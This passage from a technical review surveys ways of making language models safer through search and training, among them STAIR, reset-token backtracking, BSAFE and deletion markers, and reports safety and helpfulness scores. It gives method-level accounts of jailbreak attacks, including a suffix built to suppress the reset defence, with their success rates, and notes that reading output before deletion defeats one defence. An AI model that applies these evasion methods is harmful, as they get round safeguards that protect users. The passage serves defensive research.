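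Tuning can also make a model less suited to search, because the model that writes the best single draft may not write the best set of drafts. Suppose one model's answers are always worth 0.7, while another's are worth 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The first is better if each model writes one answer, since the second averages only 0.6. But if each writes four drafts and a perfect scorer picks the best, the second averages 0.86. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that a developer who knows how the system will choose among drafts can account for this by transforming the reward before running RLHF. This raised win rates by 3–8% over other RLHF methods when drafts were selected in the way the training assumed.

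### Training on what the search finds

No published study appears to have tested Li and colleagues' suggestion of fine-tuning a model on RAIN's answers, but the general method is well known. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial on models that generate data by gradually removing noise, describes training a student model to copy the guided procedure, which acts as the teacher. Repeating the process lets the student improve gradually.

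The closest test on language models comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*. They started with two tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, and first fine-tuned them on 20,000 answers that GPT-4o had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning. Each model then ran a Monte Carlo tree search over its own reasoning steps. Unlike RAIN, the search continued each branch to a final answer before scoring it, which avoids the problem of judging fragments. The model rated its own answers for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, both between −1 and 1, and the search combined the two:

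$$R=S\cdot H+2S$$

A safe and helpful answer scores 3, and a safe but useless one scores 1. A harmful answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is useful, because instructions for a crime do more harm when they work.

Once the search finished, Zhang and colleagues paired good and bad steps that followed the same earlier reasoning and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The improved model then ran a new search, for three rounds in all. The table shows Llama's scores on StrongREJECT (1 is best), a set of harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods, and its win rate against GPT-4 on ordinary instructions.

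| Stage | StrongREJECT | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original tuned model | 0.41 | 25.6% |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning | 0.65 | 31.2% |
| After one round of search and DPO | 0.70 | 34.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% |
| After three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% |

Safety and helpfulness rose together, whereas ordinary DPO on existing preference data raised StrongREJECT only to 0.51 and cut the win rate to 15.3%. However, about half of Llama's safety gain and about three quarters of Qwen's came before any search, from the reasoning examples that GPT-4o wrote.

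In another experiment directly relevant to Li and colleagues' proposal, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate complete answers from the first round's search trees. The StrongREJECT score fell from 0.65 to 0.62, and the win rate also fell. DPO on complete answers from the same trees gave a score of 0.67, and DPO on single steps gave 0.70. Imitation may have taught the model little because it had written those answers itself, while DPO's preference pairs also showed it what to avoid. RAIN's trees contain rejected branches with scores, so a developer could build such pairs without further search or scoring. The evidence comes from one model and one round, but it suggests that DPO on these pairs would be a better use of RAIN's output than plain fine-tuning.

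Search still helped after training. Zhang and colleagues trained a scorer for partial reasoning on the same trees and used it for best-of-N and beam search. Each method raised the final model's StrongREJECT score by about 0.06, to 0.94, closing roughly half the remaining gap to a perfect score. Each also raised the win rate by more than three points.

Other researchers vary how they build the training pairs. *PRISM* (2025) describes a tree search that produced 10,000 pairs for models that read images as well as text. GPT-4o scored the safety of each step separately, and only the helpfulness scores passed back up the tree. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a simpler method that samples several answers from the model and trains it with DPO on pairs chosen from them, so the deployed system needs no separate safety judge. The method discards questions for which no sample is safe.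 The model presumably needs the most help with those questions, and a search that could go back and try other openings might find usable answers to some of them.

### A token that restarts the answer

A developer can also train a model to rewind. The methods below are hybrids because training changes the weights and the system still deletes text while the model writes.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a special reset token to the vocabulary. When the model produces it, the system discards everything written so far and shows the user only what comes afterwards. The model can therefore reject its own unsafe output at any token, without a separate scoring prompt.

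The training data consisted of 12,260 pairs of ordinary answers and 1,367 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. For fine-tuning, the researchers cut each unsafe answer at a random point where a guard model, Llama Guard 2, already classed it as unsafe. The model learned to continue from there with the reset token and the safe answer. The training objective left out the tokens of the unsafe opening, so the model did not learn to write it. A round of DPO then rewarded resetting after an unsafe opening and penalised abandoning a safe answer for an unsafe one.

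Both stages mattered, as Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test's 1,033 prompts after fine-tuning alone and on 49.9% after DPO. Unsafe answers fell from 5.2% with ordinary training on the same data to 1.5% with resets. (The abstract gives the first figure as 6.1%, which does not match the results table.) The score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 6.68 to 7.12. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.20 to 4.96. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and judged the results, the same weakness as in CARE's main tests.

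The model resets far more often than it needs to. Strongly suppressing the reset token only doubled the share of unsafe answers, to about 3%, so most of the resets probably replaced acceptable text. On the safety prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and reduced throughput by 12%. A mild penalty on the token removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The model almost never reset on ordinary requests, but a reset can come at any point, so a service that displays text as the model writes it must either hold back the answer until it is complete or let users see text disappear when the model resets.

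RAIN and CARE remove rejected text from the context, but this method leaves it there while the model writes the new answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the bad attempt can help. Cheng and colleagues found that seeing failed reasoning hurts, but their models were not trained to handle abandoned attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack designed against the defence, which Li and colleagues did not do for RAIN. The attack searches for a suffix that makes the model produce harmful text while keeping the reset token unlikely at every position, using up to an hour of computing per request. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

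| Attack | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, with resets | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Suffix that also suppresses resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |

AutoDAN, which rewrites hand-written jailbreak prompts, did better than the attack built for the purpose. A determined attacker could therefore probably exceed the 21%.

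### Replacing only the faulty passage

Restarting is wasteful when a long and useful answer contains one offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to correct only that sentence. The model writes a marker that names the policy it broke, then repeats the faulty passage word for word to identify what to remove. It then writes a second marker and a replacement. Because each policy has its own marker, an operator can make one kind of correction rarer without affecting the others, for instance when a medical researcher needs health information.

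Gemma 2 27B wrote the training data: 128,000 questions and answers in which the answer turned harmful at some point, with a safe replacement for each harmful passage. Sel and colleagues tested the trained models by prefilling answers that began well and then turned toxic. With Gemma 2 9B, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary tuned model, 45% against a model trained to recover by resetting and 9% against BSAFE. The comparison favours BSAFE because the resetting model was trained differently from Zhang and colleagues' and the 100 test examples closely resembled BSAFE's training data. On 300 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a more independent test, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 5.7%.

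BSAFE barely changed scores on two mathematics tests, but its training data included the practice questions for both. A later paper by some of the same researchers found a serious loss in general conversation, where a model trained on data made this way won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary tuned model. Sel and colleagues did not measure the extra time or tokens that BSAFE requires.

### Naming how many tokens to delete

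In the later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), the model writes one marker for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove, then carries on. Unlike BSAFE, it doesn't repeat the bad passage, which saves an average of about 73 tokens per correction. The KV cache keeps the deleted text, and a separate program removes it from the output. A short buffer can hide the correction from the user if the passage fits in it.

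They also reversed the process for making training data, starting with a good answer from the model being trained and inserting a harmful passage at a plausible point. They therefore knew exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue. Fine-tuning on 300,000 such examples almost eliminated the loss in conversation quality, with a win rate of 49.4%.

The next training stage was reinforcement learning, with a language model as critic. The reward is +1 for an answer with no violation or for a necessary and successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and −1 for an uncorrected violation. The table shows attack success rates. The first two rows give ranges across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

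| Test | Tuned model | Reinforcement learning without deletion | Fine-tuning with deletion | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 24–28% | 22–25% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted mid-answer | 68–81% | 61–72% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient, AdvBench | 65.6% | 62.6% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

The last figure did not change when the attack also tried to suppress the deletion markers. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a point of the tuned models'. Reinforcement learning without deletion had surprisingly little effect, given that it rewarded safe answers directly, so tuning that baseline better might narrow the gap.

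Sel and colleagues suggest that their training also makes the model less likely to write harmful text in the first place. Their ablation supports this only modestly. When they blocked the markers, attack success on the harmful questions rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original tuned model. Most of the protection therefore came from deleting harmful text after the model had written it. This may be because the training rewards a corrected violation as much as a clean answer. If someone can read the output before the program deletes anything, the deployer loses much of the protection.

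The critic did not have to be highly accurate. A critic with 98% accuracy on a small validation set led to attack success rates of 1–2% on the harmful questions, and one with 82% accuracy led to 2–4%. Random errors can average out over a long training run, whereas a search during decoding has only a few verdicts on each answer. The model would still learn errors that the critic makes consistently.

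Training took about 800 GPU hours per model. RAIN takes 4.36 times as long as ordinary decoding on LLaMA 30B, so its searching would use another 800 GPU hours on a workload that ordinary decoding could handle in about 240. Trained rewinding therefore needs much less compute for a busy service, but adding a new category of harm means making new data and training again.

Some methods train a model to recover without deleting anything. In *SafeRI* (2026), a small recogniser monitors a model that reads images and text, and switches on extra trained weights when a risky passage is about to begin. The model then writes a phrase such as "I should stop here" and continues safely, but any harmful words before the switch remain. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies this kind of training to unsafe reasoning. In one example, the original model plans a harmful article from its first words, while the trained model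 considers the ethics of the request and refuses without starting a draft.
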